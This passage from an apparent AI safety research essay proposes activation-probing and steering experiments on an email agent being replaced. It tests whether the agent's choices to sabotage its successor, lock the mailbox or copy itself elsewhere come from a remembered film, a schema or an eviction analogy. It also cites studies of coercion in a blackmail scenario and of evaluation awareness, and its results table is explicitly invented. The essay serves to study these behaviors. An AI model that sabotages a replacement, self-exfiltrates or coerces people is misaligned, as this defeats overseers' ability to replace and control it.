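Answering urgent mail fits almost every source. An agent's question about how much notice it was entitled to is stronger evidence, because it fits an eviction much better than a film about a rebellious machine. Researchers can look for several such responses that fit the same source.

Researchers should decide which conclusions each source predicts before they see the agent's behavior. Thibodeau and Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus or a literal wild beast in a city. People said to find the virus's origin and prevent it from spreading, and to capture the beast and then kill or cage it. The researchers used these answers to predict what people would propose for crime described as a virus or a beast. They also tested whether the word alone was enough by having participants give a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and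 then read the report without the metaphor. The two groups' proposals did not differ.

A language model has shown similar transfer when the prompt named the familiar case. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on the framing effect, in which people prefer a sure outcome more often when the options are described as gains than as losses. The model almost always chose the sure option when the prompt didn't name the effect. When the prompt named it, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, a difference of 62 percentage points. The difference was larger in invented scenarios, at 79 points, so the model wasn't just reproducing the textbook result. It may have learned the pattern of results in such experiments and applied it to new material.

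This test can mislead if an unlisted source suggests the same conclusions. An agent that copies its files elsewhere could be reasoning from a film, an eviction or advice on making backups. Such a coincidence is less likely if several unusual conclusions all match the listed source.

### Changing the activations

The remaining test asks whether those conclusions change together when researchers alter the representation they have detected. Suppose that *d* is the direction for the film, scaled to length 1, and that *m* is the agent's average score along it while reading routine mail. The researchers can reduce the agent's film score to its ordinary level:

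new activation = *h* − (*h* · *d* − *m*) × *d*

If the score on the IT manager's note is 1.9 and *m* is 0.7, this edit subtracts 1.2 along *d* and leaves the components at right angles to *d* unchanged. If the agent then commits sabotage, locks the mailbox and copies itself less often, that would suggest it uses the representation. However, if the scores for different sources overlap, the edit will also weaken the representations of the other sources.

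Adding the direction is less informative than removing it. Steering the agent toward rebellious machines may introduce a new topic, and the agent might then write about films and act out what it has written. That would show the agent can reason from the film, but not that it was doing so before the steering.

Steering can also change a more general disposition. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) made vectors for five traits, including persistence and tool use. All five mainly made the model act more on its own and ask the user less. The persistence vector affected autonomy more than twice as strongly as persistence. Similarly, a "rebellious machine" vector might increase both sabotage and self-copying only because it makes the agent more active.

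A failed intervention is only weak evidence that the model isn't using a source. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, across 50 behaviors, how well a vector separated contrasting examples barely predicted how well it steered. The attention heads that best identify a relation may also differ from those that use it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, telling a model that it was or wasn't under evaluation changed its behavior more than steering its activations did. Researchers could therefore try stating the source in the prompt, although this has the same problem of introducing a topic.

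### A proposed experiment on the email agent

The experiment described here is a proposal with no published results. It combines the four tests and compares three candidate sources: a staff handover, a film about a rebellious machine, and an eviction.

Before running the agent, the researchers ask people what would normally happen in each source. They keep actions that people often mention for one source and rarely for the others, translate them into things an email agent can do, and publish the list:

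| Source | Predicted actions if the agent is being replaced | Predicted action if the agent is the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handover | Briefs the newer system; gives up access to the mailbox; tells regular contacts who will take over | Asks the older system for a briefing |
| Rebellious machine | Sabotages the newer system; locks the mailbox; copies itself elsewhere | Asks the manager to check whether the older system has tampered with anything |
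| Eviction | Asks how much notice it was due; appeals to someone above the manager; takes its saved settings with it | Asks when the older system will have cleared out its files |

They also predict one leftover detail from a well-known film, such as waiting until the office is empty before acting.

The experiment then has four steps:

1. Write 60 notes about replacing an AI agent, set in different workplaces. Use 30 to choose the layer, compute the three directions and set the strength of the intervention. Hold out the other 30 until all of these choices are final.
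2. Write two more versions of each held-out note, one with a new surface and the same relations, and one with the roles reversed. Run the agent 100 times on each version.
3. Record the three source scores at the end of each note, before the agent starts to reason. *Why2Speak* warns that activations taken after the reasoning may contain information copied from the explanation.
4. Repeat the runs on the original notes while reducing each source score to its ordinary level, then do the same with the control vectors.

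The control vectors are a random direction, a direction for computers and spaceships taken from passages where nothing rebels, a direction for acting without asking, and a direction for "this is a test". Each should move the activations as far as the source direction does. If lowering the computer direction reduces sabotage as much as lowering the film direction does, the researchers have no evidence that the film matters.

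Meanwhile, a baseline forecaster predicts how likely each action is on the held-out notes. It sees only the prompt and how the agent behaved on the first 30 notes. Another copy of the forecaster also sees the source scores. The error on each prediction is:

error = (predicted probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the agent takes the action and 0 otherwise. If the agent sabotages the newer system, a forecast of 30% has a squared error of 0.49 and a forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The detector is useful for prediction only if it lowers the average error on held-out notes. A third copy could read the agent's written reasoning instead, to test whether that evidence, which is easier to get, does as well.

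The table gives invented results for an agent that often behaves like the film machine. "Film actions" is the average rate of sabotaging the newer system, locking the mailbox and self-copying.

| Measurement | One remembered film | Abstract schema | Mixture of film and handover | Direct association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film actions, original notes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Film actions, new surface | 12% | 38% | 36% | 10% |
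| Film actions, roles reversed | 3% | 3% | 3% | 37% |
| Suspects the older system, roles reversed | 30% | 30% | 28% | 3% |
| Waits for an empty office, among runs with film actions | 60% | 8% | 10% | 8% |
| Briefs the newer system, among runs with film actions | 4% | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| Film actions, film direction lowered | 8% | 9% | 9% | 34% |
| Film actions, computer topic lowered | 37% | 38% | 37% | 12% |

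The best sign that the model is using one remembered film is a detail left over from that film. The film's influence would also probably fade when surface features change, since the new situation then has less in common with the film. A schema's influence should persist through those changes and produce no leftover detail. With a mixture, the agent would brief the newer system and sabotage it in the same run, and lowering the film direction should reduce the sabotage but not the briefing. A direct association's influence would persist when the roles are reversed and depend more on the topic than on the film direction.

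An agent could also have no source and just protect its own position. It would then stop the sabotage when the roles are reversed, as in the first three columns, but have little reason to suspect the older system. Real results would probably be less clear, since an agent that draws on a different film each time might appear to have a schema.

The agent would need open weights and behavior that varies. Qwen3.5-9B has open weights and had the third-highest rate of self-preservation among the 15 models in Zhang and colleagues' study. Runs on the same note resemble one another, so the results depend more on the 30 held-out notes than on the total number of runs.

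### Published studies that come close

The closest experiment to this one on an email agent is in Hryszko (2026), *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*. Hryszko suspected that training models both to serve users and to be suspicious of them creates a conflict like the one behind Hal's breakdown, and used the Summit Bridge blackmail scenario to test this idea against a rival account based on goals. Hryszko added to the prompt a passage about trusting colleagues, a passage about colleagues with doubts, or neutral facts about the company. If Hryszko's account was right, trust would reduce coercion and distrust would increase it. Under the rival account, trust would have little effect.

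Trust reduced coercive behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro from 41.5% to 19.0%. Distrust did not increase it (37.5%). The other three models were coercive too rarely to test the predictions. The trust passage also told the model that it was not being tested, so the reduction might not come from trust alone. Hryszko did not examine activations or test whether the model had matched its situation to Hal's.

In *Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Shu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on two versions of harmful medical advice, one with the metaphors masked and the other with the same number of random tokens masked. Masking the metaphors reduced misaligned answers about security from 47.1% to 28.8%, and about law from 28.0% to 19.3%. This suggests that metaphors help bad behavior spread between subjects. But random tokens include many words like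 "the", so masking metaphors may also have removed more of the harmful content.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides a precedent for the forecasting part of the design. One of its tasks asks whether a price lies between two limits. The researchers first located the intermediate results that the model uses on familiar prompts. They then copied the corresponding results from an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, into runs on familiar prompts. If this reproduced the model's answer to the unfamiliar prompt, they predicted that the answer was correct. Across five tasks, their best method improved the average score for separating right from wrong answers by 13.84% over earlier methods, including ordinary probes and the model's own confidence.

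To use this method, researchers must first describe the steps that lead to a correct answer, which is easy when the task is comparing prices. For the email agent, they would need to specify which parts of a handover the model represents and how those parts lead to an action, then find those steps in the model's activations.
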